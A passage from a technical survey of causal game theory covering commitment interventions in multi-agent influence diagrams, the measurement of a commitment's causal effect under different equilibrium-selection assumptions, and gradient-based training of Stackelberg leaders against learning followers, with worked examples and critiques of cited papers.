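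The intervention do(D1 = B) instead fixes the leader's action directly, cutting the arrow from Π1 to D1. If it happens after both players have chosen their policies, the follower has already settled on L, and the leader gets 1 instead of 3. Hammond and colleagues note that for a single agent that remembers enough of its past decisions, changing an action's probabilities is essentially equivalent to changing the rule behind it. With several agents, the two can differ because the others may respond to the rule.

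### Before or after the policies

Agents can see a pre-policy intervention before they choose their policies, while a post-policy intervention comes too late for them to adapt. To analyze a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then finds its equilibria, whereas for a post-policy intervention one finds the equilibria of the original game and then makes the change.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with Michael Spence's model of the job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether the worker has a degree and decides whether to offer a job. The worker gains 5 from a job, but loses 1 by going to university if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

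The game has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the worker never goes to university and always gets the job, for a payoff of 5. In the second, the worker always goes and always gets the job, for an average payoff of 3.5. In the third, lazy workers don't go, hard workers go half the time, and the firm hires every graduate and four fifths of non-graduates, which gives the worker an average payoff of 4.

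Suppose an intervention fixes the worker's policy. The table gives the worker's average payoff if the firm finds out too late to adapt (hidden) and if it knows beforehand (visible). Hammond and colleagues work out the hidden case of "always go" and the visible case of the lottery, and the other entries follow from the same payoffs.

| Worker's policy | Firm finds out too late | Firm knows beforehand |
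|---|---|---|
| Always go | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Go if selected by an even lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Never go | 0 to 3, or 4, or 5 | 5 |

The hidden changes have a range of results because the firm keeps its policy from whichever equilibrium the two had reached. For instance, if no worker was going to university, the firm never saw a graduate, and its policy towards graduates could be anything. A worker forced to go might then always get the job or never get it. When the firm knows the worker's policy, it does best to hire every applicant it meets, so each commitment has a single result. A worker who could visibly commit to never going would get 5, the same as in the worker's best equilibrium. The firm's average payoff would be 0.5, as it is in all three kinds of equilibrium, so this commitment selects the worker's best equilibrium without lowering the firm's payoff.

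Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what agents know when they choose their policies, and that the order in which they act does not necessarily determine this. In this game, the worker acts first and the firm sees the result but may not know the policy that produced it.

### When only some agents can see the change

Hammond and colleagues' two categories cover only interventions that everyone can adapt to and interventions that nobody can. Mishra and colleagues remove this restriction, starting from four primitive interventions. The examples here apply these interventions to the Letchford-Conitzer game.

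| Primitive intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Fix a variable, or replace its probabilities | Force the leader's action to be B |
| Fix a mechanism | Commit the leader to a policy, or change a payoff table |
| Add a variable | Give the follower a noisy signal of the leader's action |
| Remove a variable | Take that signal away again |

Mishra and colleagues prove that any intervention on a causal game is some combination of these. Their proof adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one and then attaches the new rationality relations, so the combination it provides may be no simpler than a description of the new game from scratch.

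Next, they let each agent see a different subset of the interventions. They show that it's always possible to arrange the interventions in a sequence so that each agent chooses its policy at a point where the game looks the way that agent believes it to be. The sequence can include undoing an earlier change. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Sort the interventions into batches, and assign each agent to the batch after which it chooses its policy.
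2. Apply the first batch and find a rational outcome of the resulting game.
3. Fix the policies of the agents assigned to that batch, using the outcome just found.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch, then calculate the payoffs in the final game.

Mishra and colleagues' listing fixes the policies before it applies the batch, but their examples work only in the order given here.

Public and secret commitments to B use the same two batches of interventions. The first is empty and the second contains do(Π1 = B). Under a public commitment, the follower chooses after the second batch. It sees that the leader will play B, so it plays R, and the leader gets 3. Under a secret commitment, the follower chooses after the first batch, when the only equilibrium is (T, L), so it settles on L. The second batch then changes the leader's policy to B, and the outcome is (B, L).

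Mishra and colleagues write that the leader gets 2 in the secret case, but their payoff table gives 1 at (B, L) and 2 at (T, L). Secret commitment therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1, because the leader gives up its better action and gets nothing in return. A payoff of 2 would wrongly imply that secret commitment does the leader no harm.

The same method can describe a false commitment. Suppose the first batch commits the leader to B, the follower chooses its policy, and the second batch undoes the commitment. The follower plays R, the leader is free again and plays T, and the four cases compare as follows:

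| Case | Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | (T, L) | 2 | 1 |
| Public commitment to B | (B, R) | 3 | 2 |
| Secret commitment to B | (B, L) | 1 | 0 |
| False commitment to B | (T, R) | 4 | 0 |

The false commitment gives the leader its highest payoff only because the follower trusts what it sees. In the algorithm, each agent assumes that its own view of the game is true and that the others share it. A follower that suspected a trick would play L, but the algorithm has no step at which a follower could become suspicious. The modeller could add a noisy signal as a chance node and let the follower reason about it, but would have to specify the follower's doubt explicitly.

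Mishra and colleagues use a similar deception in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each get −1 if both stay silent and −2 if both betray the other. If only one betrays, that one gets 0 and the other gets −5. Only Alice sees a change that lets both go free if both stay silent, so Bob still betrays her. Alice now thinks that mutual silence and mutual betrayal are both equilibria. If she chooses evenly between silence and betrayal, the seemingly helpful change lowers their average total payoff from −4 to −4.5.

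This example depends on how Alice selects an equilibrium. Under the payoffs she sees, betrayal is never worse for her than silence, and it's better if Bob betrays her. A cautious Alice would betray him, and the total would stay at −4. The figure of −4.5 comes from giving her two choices equal probability. The algorithm likewise draws one rational outcome uniformly at random whenever there are several. Mishra and colleagues don't offer evidence that agents follow this selection rule. In the job-market game, where the equilibria form a continuous range, it isn't clear what a uniform draw would mean.

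### What the diagrams add

The mechanised graph can show whether a commitment could influence a follower at all. If there is no arrow from the leader's rule to the follower's, no commitment by the leader can change the follower's best responses, whatever the payoffs are. For instance, if the follower's payoff in the Letchford-Conitzer game didn't depend on the leader's action, there would be no arrow from D1 to U2 and therefore none from Π1 to Π2. With several followers, the leader may also affect one follower through another, so one has to check chains of arrows too.

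An arrow shows only that a commitment might matter. In Pigou's road network, each follower's travel time depends on where the leader sends its drivers, but every follower takes the short road anyway.

Mishra and colleagues also count the variables one must intervene on to remove such a dependence. In the Letchford-Conitzer game, one is enough. If the follower knows that an intervention has fixed the leader's action at B, it has no reason to consider the leader's policy. In the job-market game, forcing every worker to go to university has the same effect on the firm. Intervening on an action can therefore remove an arrow between two policies elsewhere in the graph, which is easy to miss in a payoff table.

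Diagrams can also simplify the search for equilibria. Hammond and colleagues show that a diagram often reveals more subgames, or self-contained parts of a game, than a tree of all possible moves. Requiring sensible play within each subgame then rules out more empty threats.

However, the diagrams don't determine which equilibrium several followers will reach. In the joint-or-alone game, when the leader commits to joint, this cuts the arrows into its rule, but the two followers' rules still have arrows to each other, so with h = 3 all three of their equilibria remain possible. Hammond and colleagues allow a modeller to report the result for each equilibrium, give bounds, or assign probabilities to the policies. Those probabilities have to come from outside the diagram, for example from a model of how the followers learn.

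The basic version also assumes that all agents know the probabilities and payoffs. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is intractable in general, and demonstrate it only on small teaching examples. For a game as simple as Letchford and Conitzer's, the main benefit is stating precisely what the leader fixes and what the follower knows about it.

### Hidden causes

Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Sequential Causal Games*, argue that multi-agent influence diagrams are "fundamentally associational", meaning that the arrows represent probabilistic dependence or available information, but not the effects of interventions. They add that the diagrams cannot represent hidden confounders, which are unobserved causes of both an agent's action and its payoff.

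The first criticism fits Koller and Milch's original diagrams reasonably well. Hammond and colleagues place those diagrams between models of association and models of intervention, since an arrow between two chance nodes need not be causal. But causal games require the arrows to be causal, and they give do(Π1 = π) a definite meaning. Hammond and colleagues also define structural causal games, which can be used to answer counterfactual questions such as how a worker who didn't go to university would have fared if they had gone. Maiti and Bareinboim refer to earlier work from their group for the case against causal games, rather than arguing it in this paper.

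Hidden confounders are a more serious difficulty. In a structural causal game, each variable has its own unobserved source of randomness, and Hammond and colleagues assume that these sources are independent. The modeller must therefore add a node for any hidden cause that two variables share.

Maiti and Bareinboim use a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to show why this could matter. Each prisoner's circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence, are favourable 40% of the time. The prisoners can't see their circumstances, but their instincts respond to them. In one environment, a prisoner's instinct is to stay silent when circumstances are favourable and to betray otherwise. In the other, it is the opposite. Prisoners who ignore their instincts face the same average payoffs in both environments, and get −1.9 each if they always betray. Prisoners who follow their instincts get 0 each in the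 first environment and about −2.4 in the second.

A table of average payoffs for deliberate actions can't distinguish these environments, but a causal game can if the modeller knows what to include. One could draw the circumstances as a chance node with arrows to the payoffs and to a second chance node, the instinct. The prisoner sees the instinct before deciding, so following it, ignoring it and doing the opposite would be ordinary decision rules. Maiti and Bareinboim later make much the same translation in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, where the agents play a Bayesian game at each state with their instincts as private information.

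So influence diagrams can represent games with hidden causes. The criticism still applies when the modeller doesn't know about the hidden cause or can't describe it. Maiti and Bareinboim use diagrams that can mark two variables as sharing an unobserved cause without specifying it. They also claim in their abstract that their games strictly generalise multi-agent influence diagrams, but they prove theorems comparing their games only with game trees and Markov games.

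### A causal extension that did not help

Maiti and Bareinboim distinguish three ways an agent can act. It can follow its instinct, choose deliberately without regard to it, or notice it and then decide what to do. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's best response is at least as good when it can act in the third way as when it is limited to either of the first two, because it can still follow its instinct or ignore it.

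In *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games*, Thumm (2026) tested whether these distinctions help when a leader acts before a follower. The leader chose both an action and one of the three ways of acting. Depending on the version, the follower saw only the action, the action and how the leader had chosen it, or a noisy signal. Thumm then compared the two players' total payoff with that in the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium.

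The tests covered 50 randomly generated games with two to five actions per player, in which the players' instincts ranged from poor to good. They also covered ten runs of each of five game types that Thumm designed to favour the causal approach, including a stag hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma. The total payoff was the same as in the Stackelberg equilibrium in all 100 cases. A separate simulation of 240 procurement contracts showed no savings either. Leaders followed their instincts in 96% of cases, but took the same actions they would have chosen deliberately.

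Thumm's explanation is that a follower responds to the leader's action, regardless of how the leader chose it. If the leader's instincts are good, they lead to the same action the leader would have chosen by deliberating, and if they are poor, the leader ignores them. Thumm concludes that causal reasoning cannot give any advantage under solution concepts based on best responses.

The tests don't fully support that conclusion. In some of the designed games, the extension had little to improve. In a stag hunt, for example, the leader already brings about the best outcome by visibly choosing stag. The Prisoner's Dilemma leaves more room for improvement, but with the standard payoffs a best-responding follower defects whatever the leader's instincts are.

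The explanation also fails when the leader's action reveals something that the follower cares about. In the job-market game, the firm hires every applicant without a degree if it knows that a lottery decides who goes to university. In the equilibrium where only some hard workers go, it hires four fifths of the applicants without a degree, because not having one is a sign of laziness. The firm treats the same action differently in the two cases because the policy behind the action is different. Thumm's result is therefore evidence about the games tested, and it leaves open whether causal reasoning could help a leader whose instincts carry private information. It also has little bearing on the use of do(Π1 = π) to describe commitment, since Thumm's benchmark, the Stackelberg equilibrium, already includes the leader's commitment.

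## Measuring the causal effect of a commitment

A mechanised graph can show that a commitment might matter to the followers, but a leader also wants to know how much more likely the commitment makes its preferred outcome. If the game has several equilibria, with or without the commitment, measuring this effect requires the probability that the agents reach each one. Different ways of assigning these probabilities can even change the sign of the measured effect.

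### The definition

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games*, define the causal effect of a commitment as a difference between two probabilities. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied Colonel Blotto games.) Let E(c) be the set of equilibria after the leader makes commitment c, and let E be the set when nobody commits. For a desired outcome y,

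effect(c) = Σ_{e in E(c)} Pr(y | e) P_c(e) − Σ_{e in E} Pr(y | e) P(e),

with integrals in place of the sums if the equilibria form a continuous range. Pr(y | e) is the probability of the outcome when the agents play equilibrium e, and it follows from the game and the policies. P_c and P are the selection distributions, which give the probability that the agents reach each equilibrium with and without the commitment.

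Their example is a household robot and a person with rubbish to take out. The robot can help or cook, and the person can do the job with the robot or call in outside help. The robot's payoff comes first:

| | Person works with robot | Person calls in help |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot helps** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Robot cooks** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If the robot commits to helping, the person gets 2 from working with it and 1 from calling in help, so they work together and the first sum is 1. The second sum is the probability s that they would have worked together without the commitment, so the effect is 1 − s. The payoffs in the table don't determine s. A household where the two always work together without a commitment and one where they never do could have the same payoffs, but the commitment would have an effect of 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

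The selection distribution therefore has to come from outside the game. It also has to assign probabilities to whole equilibria, because if the robot and the person each tossed their own coin to choose between their two actions, they would often choose a combination that is not an equilibrium.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition for agents that share a task. The desired outcome is that the payoff from the shared task, plus the payoff from a secondary goal assigned to one agent, reaches a target value. The paper also assumes that the intervention narrows the set of equilibria to a smaller set containing the preferred one. This assumption holds for the robot but not for the Letchford-Conitzer game, where committing to B leads to an outcome that was not an equilibrium before the commitment.

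Their formula uses the same symbol for the selection distribution in both sums. If the distributions were the same, the first sum would only leave out terms of the second, and no intervention could have a positive effect. The formula they use in practice avoids this by making the selection probabilities depend on the intervention.

Both papers point out that the second sum is the same for every commitment, so a leader can ignore it when comparing commitments. The leader still has to include it when deciding whether to commit at all.

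### Where the selection probabilities come from

The simplest choice is to treat all equilibria as equally likely, as Mishra and colleagues do in their algorithm. In the robot game, counting only the equilibria in which nobody randomises gives s = 1/2 and an effect of 1/2. Including the mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates half the time, lowers s to 5/12 and raises the effect to 7/12.

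The result can also depend on how finely the modeller describes the actions. Suppose the robot can cook either soup or stew, with the same payoffs. There are now two equilibria in which it cooks and one in which it helps, so uniform sampling of pure equilibria gives s = 1/3 and an effect of 2/3 for the commitment to take out the rubbish.

If only pure equilibria are counted, a commitment can leave a game with none. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two players each get 3 for making the same choice among rock, paper and scissors, which gives three pure equilibria. A judge then restores the usual rules, and no pure equilibrium remains. If an agent makes several decisions without remembering the earlier ones, the baseline game itself may have no equilibrium in which the agent randomises separately at each decision. Liu and colleagues show that fixing some of the policies can create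 one, but the effect is then undefined because there is no baseline equilibrium to compare it with.

A second approach uses a learning process to produce the distribution. In the version Liu and colleagues use for computation, the other agents first learn their responses to every possible commitment, and the leader then evaluates the outcome by summing over all combinations of the resulting policies. The sum can therefore include cases where the agents have not reached an equilibrium.

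The 2025 paper's example of two logistics companies shows how much the learning process can matter. The companies share a warehouse, and each can operate to save space or to gain speed. Each gets 9 if both choose space and 5 if both choose speed. If they differ, the one that chose space gets 3 and the other gets 6. Committing one company to space makes space the other's only best response.

Without a commitment, space is the better choice for a company that thinks the other is more than 40% likely to choose it. If both companies start with the same estimate of that probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, they reach space 60% of the time, so the commitment's effect is 0.4. Sampling the pure equilibria uniformly gives an effect of 0.5. Under log-linear learning with very little noise, the long-run effect is close to 0, because space is risk-dominant and the companies would end up choosing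 it without the commitment.

The third approach avoids probabilities by comparing worst and best cases. Mishra and colleagues count an intervention as successful if the desired outcome is at least as likely in every equilibrium afterwards as in any equilibrium before:

min_{e in E(c)} Pr(y | e) ≥ max_{e in E} Pr(y | e).

They apply this to the job-market game by supposing that everyone becomes hard-working. The worker then always gets the job in every equilibrium, so the change passes. Doing nothing fails, because in one of the original equilibria the worker sometimes doesn't get the job. Mishra and colleagues give the chance of getting the job in that equilibrium as 0.9, but this is the chance for a hard-working applicant. The average over both kinds of applicant is 0.85, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

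An intervention that passes this test can't lower the chance of the outcome, whatever the selection distributions are. But the test is so demanding that even doing nothing, which does no harm, fails it whenever the original equilibria differ in how likely they make the outcome. A useless intervention can also pass if the outcome was impossible before and remains impossible.

### The joint-or-alone game

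The joint-or-alone game shows how much the treatments can differ. Each of three players gets 2 for each other player who joins if they join, and h = 2.5 if they stay alone. The desired outcome is that all three join. In equilibrium, the uncommitted players may all join or all stay alone, whether or not one player has committed to joining.

Sampling the pure equilibria uniformly gives a probability of one half both before and after the commitment, so the effect is 0. The number of equilibria hasn't changed, and uniform sampling doesn't reflect how much easier one of them has become to reach.

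Now suppose the uncommitted players are learners who share a starting propensity to join, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They become more likely to join if joining has a higher payoff than staying alone at their current propensity, and less likely if it has a lower one. Without a commitment, they end up joining if they start above 0.625, which has probability 0.375. Committing one player to joining lowers the threshold to 0.25 and raises the probability to 0.75, so the effect of the commitment is 0.375.

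| Selection distribution | All join, no commitment | All join, with commitment | Effect | Leader's payoff, no commitment | Leader's payoff, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over pure equilibria | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Uniform over all equilibria | 0.41 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Learners with a shared random start | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 3.06 | 3.00 |
| Log-linear learning, very little noise, long run | near 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 2.5 | near 4 |
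| No assumption | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2.5 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

The negative effect in the second row comes from the mixed equilibria. In the original game's mixed equilibrium, players join with probability 0.625. After the commitment, followers join with probability 0.25. These probabilities are also the learners' thresholds. Lowering the threshold helps learners reach joint play but makes joint play rarer in the mixed equilibrium. These learners move away from the mixed equilibrium if they start on either side of it, so giving it a third of the probability is hard to justify here.

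The last row shows why bounds alone are of little use in this game. If the two selection distributions can be anything, the effect can be anything from −1 to 1. The learning model narrows the range even if the distribution of starting propensities is unknown, provided that it is the same with and without the commitment. If F(t) is the probability that learners start at or below t, then

effect = F(0.625) − F(0.25),

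which can't be negative. It is 1 if learners always start between 0.3 and 0.6, and 0 if they always start below 0.2 or always above 0.7.

### When the commitment pays the leader

The commitment doubles the chance of joint play among these learners, from 0.375 to 0.75, but slightly lowers the leader's expected payoff. The expected payoff is 0.375 × 4 + 0.625 × 2.5 = 3.06 without the commitment and 0.75 × 4 = 3.00 with it, because a committed leader gets nothing when the followers stay alone.

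For starting propensities between 0.25 and 0.625, the commitment raises the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 4, which adds 1.5 × 0.375 = 0.56 to the average. For propensities below 0.25, it lowers the payoff from 2.5 to 0, which subtracts 2.5 × 0.25 = 0.63. The leader can't avoid this loss by joining only part of the time. If it commits to joining with probability r ≥ 0.25, its expected payoff is 2.5 − 3.5r + 4r², which is never more than 3.

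For any h between 2 and 4, the leader's expected payoff is 4 − h + h²/4 without the commitment and 8 − 2h with it. Committing therefore raises the leader's expected payoff if h² + 4h is less than 16, which means h is below 2√5 − 2, or about 2.47. When h is below 2, the followers always join after the commitment and the leader gets 4, so committing is also better in that range.

| h | Chance that all join, without and with commitment | Leader's payoff, without and with | Each follower's payoff, without and with |
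|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.625, 1 | 3.06, 4 | 3.06, 4 |
| 2.25 | 0.44, 0.88 | 3.02, 3.50 | 3.02, 3.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.375, 0.75 | 3.06, 3.00 | 3.06, 3.63 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 3.25, 2.00 | 3.25, 3.50 |

The followers gain on average at every h below 4, since they can always stay alone. At h = 2.5, the commitment raises the players' combined expected payoff from 9.19 to 10.25, so the followers could easily compensate the leader for its loss. Above about h = 2.79, their gains are too small to do so. At h = 3, the commitment still doubles the chance of the best outcome, but it lowers the combined expected payoff from 9.75 to 9.

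The causal effect doesn't reflect this loss because it measures only how often the desired outcome happens, not what the agents get when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues chose an outcome instead of a payoff because exact payoffs are hard to specify for people. That is a reasonable concern, but a leader that maximises the effect may be accepting a large loss whenever the desired outcome doesn't happen.

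The condition for a commitment to benefit the leader does not require a uniform starting distribution. At h = 2.5, the leader gains if F(0.25) < 0.375 F(0.625), meaning that fewer than 37.5% of the groups that would stay alone without a commitment still do so with one. Under the uniform distribution the figure is 40%, so the leader narrowly loses.

### Whether some commitment always helps

Liu and colleagues prove in an appendix that some intervention does not lower the probability of the desired outcome, and that some intervention maximises the effect. They assume that the leader's possible policies form a compact set, as the probabilities over a finite list of actions do, and that the outcome's probability after the intervention is an upper semicontinuous function of the policy. This means that when a sequence of policies approaches a given policy, the probability at that policy is at least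 as high as any value the probabilities along the sequence approach. The function may jump, but it must take the higher value at the jump. The 2025 paper repeats the proposition with nearly the same proof.

The appendix proves the first claim in one sentence, using the fact that the leader can make an empty intervention. If the leader does nothing and the agents select equilibria as before, the effect is 0. This is true but doesn't apply to commitment, because a leader that does nothing has not committed to any policy.

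The claim can be false if the leader must commit to something. Suppose that in the joint-or-alone game with h = 2.5, the players always join when nobody commits, but whenever one player commits, both followers take it as a sign that something is wrong and stay alone. This behaviour is consistent with the theory because staying alone is an equilibrium for the followers after every commitment. The probability of joint play is then 0 for every commitment, and this constant function is continuous and satisfies the proposition's assumptions. Yet every commitment lowers the probability of joint play from 1 to 0.

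The first claim therefore needs an assumption that links equilibrium selection before and after the commitment. A sufficient assumption is that when the leader commits to a policy it might have played anyway, the followers respond as they do in the original equilibria where the leader plays that policy. The original probability of the outcome is then the average of its probabilities under the leader's equilibrium policies, weighted by how often each policy occurs. At least one of these policies must make the outcome at least as likely as the average, and the leader can commit to that one. Von Stengel and Zamir's argument that a leader who can randomise does not lose by committing has the same structure.

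But this assumption is strong. In the learning model, the followers always join in the original equilibria where the leader joins, but only 75% of the time when the leader commits to joining. The effect is still positive because every group that would have joined without the commitment also joins with it. This weaker condition holds because the commitment lowers the threshold without changing the starting propensities.

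In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues give the targeted agent an extra input instead of fixing its policy. This makes their version of the first claim more plausible, because a blank input is more similar to a non-blank one than doing nothing is to a commitment. The claim still requires that the blank input not change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Jumps in the followers' response

The second claim follows from a standard theorem. Take a sequence of policies whose probabilities approach the highest possible value. Because the set is compact, a subsequence converges to a policy in the set, and by upper semicontinuity that policy reaches the highest value. The proof is valid, but the claim depends on whether upper semicontinuity is a reasonable assumption.

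Both papers use rock-paper-scissors to explain why they don't assume that the follower's response is fully continuous in the leader's policy. If the leader plays each action a third of the time, the follower is indifferent and in equilibrium also plays each a third of the time. If the leader plays rock slightly less often, paper is no longer a best response, and the follower's probability of playing it drops from a third to 0.

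Upper semicontinuity allows this drop, but the same example also violates upper semicontinuity. If the leader plays rock slightly more often and reduces the other two actions equally, paper becomes the follower's only best response and its probability jumps from a third to 1. The value at the equal mixture is therefore lower than at these nearby mixtures. If the desired outcome is that the follower plays paper, a maximum still exists because the leader can commit to rock.

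In the Letchford-Conitzer game, there may be no commitment that maximizes the probability of a desired outcome, such as the leader playing T and the follower playing R. If the leader commits to playing T with probability p below 2/3, the follower plays R, so the outcome has probability p. When p is 2/3, the follower is indifferent, and if it chooses by tossing a coin, the outcome has probability 1/3. When p is above 2/3, the outcome has probability 0. The leader can therefore bring the outcome's probability as close to 2/3 as it likes but can't reach it.

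The leader loses very little from the missing maximum in this case, since p = 0.66 is almost as good. Upper semicontinuity does hold in a finite game if the followers always play the equilibrium that makes the desired outcome most likely, because a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. This is the optimistic leader's assumption again, with the probability of an outcome in place of the leader's payoff. Under uniform sampling or a learning rule, one has to check whether the assumption holds.

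### What data can identify

A leader that doesn't know the selection distribution might try to estimate it from past play. Suppose it has records of many groups that played the joint-or-alone game with h = 2.5, with nobody committed and with starting propensities spread evenly from 0 to 1. In every group where the first player joined, the others joined too. The leader might conclude that committing to join always works, but it works only 75% of the time. The starting propensity is a hidden common cause of everyone's choices, and in the records the first player joined only in groups that were optimistic to begin with.

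Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, study when such effects can be recovered from data on agents that respond to one another. They include the selection rule in the definition of the game, alongside the players, payoffs and equilibrium concept, and they allow interventions on the rule itself. One of their theorems adapts a standard adjustment formula:

Pr(y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z Pr(y | X = x, z) Pr(z).

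Here X is the variable that the intervention fixes, and z stands for observed background conditions that the intervention doesn't affect. The estimate is the frequency of y among cases with X = x and the same z, averaged over all values of z. Among other conditions, z must account for the common causes, X = x must occur at every value of z, and selection must be stable under the intervention.

Recording the starting propensities would not fix the leader's estimate, because no uncommitted player ends up joining in a group that starts below 0.625. The records therefore don't show what happens when a leader joins such a group, which is where a commitment might change the outcome. They would need to include some leaders who joined for unrelated reasons, preferably at random, while the others were still pessimistic. The theorem also requires the equations describing the agents' behaviour to have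 a unique solution, so it doesn't apply to a game with several equilibria unless something else determines which one is selected.

Dadgostari and Nazemi exclude selection among multiple equilibria from their main result on identifying interventions in games. Their results are more useful when a commitment moves a single equilibrium, as in Stackelberg's duopoly. In one of their examples, each of two firms cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the other produces. Each firm's output also depends on observed conditions and random shocks. With the observed conditions held fixed, the two outputs have a correlation of −0.80.

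The shocks to the two firms are equally variable, so a regression of one output on the other would also have a slope of −0.8. A leader that relied on this slope would expect its rival to cut output by 0.8 units for each additional unit the leader committed to, but the rival would actually cut only 0.5. The regression mixes the rival's response to the leader with the leader's response to the rival. The leader could isolate the rival's response by using changes in something that directly affects only the leader's output, such as the leader's costs. If a change in those costs raises the leader's output by 1.33 units and lowers the rival's by 0.67, the estimated response is −0.67/1.33, or about −0.5.

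Without such a condition, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the effect. A linear model of two agents has four unknowns (two response strengths and two shock variances), but the data provide only two variances and a covariance. If the shocks are Gaussian, the data contain no other information about these unknowns. Dadgostari and Nazemi construct two models with the same variances and covariances, but raising one variable by a unit changes another by 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If the shocks are non-Gaussian, the effect can be identified in some of these cases.

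Using an equilibrium concept that gives only one answer also avoids the selection problem. In a logit equilibrium, agents choose better-paying actions more often but not always, and each agent's probabilities are consistent with the others'. Dadgostari and Nazemi note that such an equilibrium is unique if the agents are imprecise enough. In the joint-or-alone game with h = 2.5, suppose the odds of joining are e^d, where d is the expected payoff from joining minus the payoff from staying alone. Without a commitment, each player joins about 11.5% of the time in the only equilibrium, so all three almost never join. With one player committed, each follower joins about 72% of the time and both join about 52% of the time. The effect is about 0.51, and the leader's payoff rises from 2.27 to 2.87. The modeller has to supply a noise level instead of a selection distribution, and with much less noise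 the game has several equilibria again.

When the followers are learning programs, the leader can train them many times with and without the commitment and count the outcomes. If the true probability of success is 0.75 with the commitment and 0.375 without it, five runs of each kind estimate the difference with a standard error of about 0.29, which is nearly as large as the effect. Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments used five random seeds, though they compare average returns, which may vary less than a count of successes. A hundred runs of each kind would reduce the error to about 0.065. Starting each pair of runs from the same propensity would achieve the same precision with about 44% fewer runs, because the two runs in a pair would then differ only if the commitment changed the result.

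## Training a leader against followers that learn

A leader choosing between two commitments can train the followers under each one and count the outcomes. If the leader's policy is a neural network with millions of parameters, there are far too many policies to compare this way. The leader has to learn which direction to change its policy in, and ordinary learning algorithms often get this wrong because they ignore how the followers respond to the change.

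### The missing term in the leader's gradient

Take Stackelberg's duopoly in simple units. The leader produces x, the follower produces y, the price is 1 − x − y and production costs nothing. The profits are

U_L = x(1 − x − y) and U_F = y(1 − x − y).

Suppose each firm keeps adjusting its own output in the direction that raises its own profit, treating the other's output as fixed. These directions are the partial derivatives

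∂U_L/∂x = 1 − 2x − y and ∂U_F/∂y = 1 − x − 2y.

Both are zero only at x = y = 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9, as in the Nash equilibrium.

For any x, the follower's derivative is zero at y = (1 − x)/2, so the follower cuts its output by half a unit for each unit the leader adds. A leader that takes this into account uses the total derivative:

dU_L/dx = ∂U_L/∂x + (∂U_L/∂y)(dy/dx) = (1 − 2x − y) + (−x)(−1/2) = 1 − 3x/2 − y.

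Substituting the follower's response gives 1/2 − x, which is zero at x = 1/2. The follower then produces 1/4, the price is 1/4, and the profits are 1/8 for the leader and 1/16 for the follower.

At x = y = 1/3, the ordinary gradient is 0 and the total derivative is 1/6. If the leader raised its output to 0.4 and the follower stayed at 1/3, the leader's profit would fall from 0.111 to 0.107. But the follower would respond by cutting its output to 0.3, and the leader would earn 0.12.

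A learner that treats the follower as fixed can only settle where its own policy is at least locally a best response to the follower's, and a Stackelberg leader's policy often isn't. Slowing the leader's learning doesn't solve this. Even if the follower always converges before the leader moves, the leader's ordinary gradient becomes 1/2 − 3x/2, which is still zero at x = 1/3.

### Nested training

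The most direct remedy is to let the followers finish learning before judging the leader's policy:

1. Fix the leader's policy.
2. Reset the followers and train them until their policies stop changing.
3. Freeze the followers, play fresh games and record the leader's average payoff.
4. Change the leader's policy, repeat the first three steps, and keep the change if the average rises.

In the duopoly, this leader would try 0.4, see its profit rise to 0.12 and keep raising its output until it reached 1/2. The method needs no derivatives and no knowledge of the followers' payoffs, but it assumes that the followers' training converges. It also takes a lot of computation, because the followers must be fully retrained each time the leader tries a new policy.

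Some training shortcuts can lead to the wrong policy. One is to let the followers continue from where they stopped instead of resetting them. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tried this with the two friends who prefer different restaurants, and the pair could get stuck at the follower's favourite. Another is to count the leader's payoffs while the followers are still learning. When they made the leader's favourite restaurant barely worthwhile for the follower, a leader whose payoffs counted during learning no longer chose that restaurant reliably. When they also penalised the leader for eating alone, it consistently chose the wrong one. A leader may have good reason to care about the learning period, for example if the followers are people who have to live through it, but it is then maximising something other than its Stackelberg payoff.

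Stopping the followers' training early also changes the result. Suppose the follower in the duopoly resumes from its last output and changes it by a tenth of its gradient at each step. The leader adjusts its own output to raise its profit after k of these steps. They settle at the following points:

| Follower steps the leader anticipates | Leader's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.1111 |
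| 1 | 0.357 | 0.1148 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.1225 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.1247 |
| unlimited | 0.500 | 0.1250 |

Five steps give about four fifths of the gain here, but a follower that learned more slowly would need more. Gerstgrasser and Parkes distinguish Stackelberg training from opponent shaping, in which an agent deliberately lets the others learn only a little between its own updates and tries to exploit how they learn. A Stackelberg policy should still work however much the others adapt.

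### Implicit gradients on two time scales

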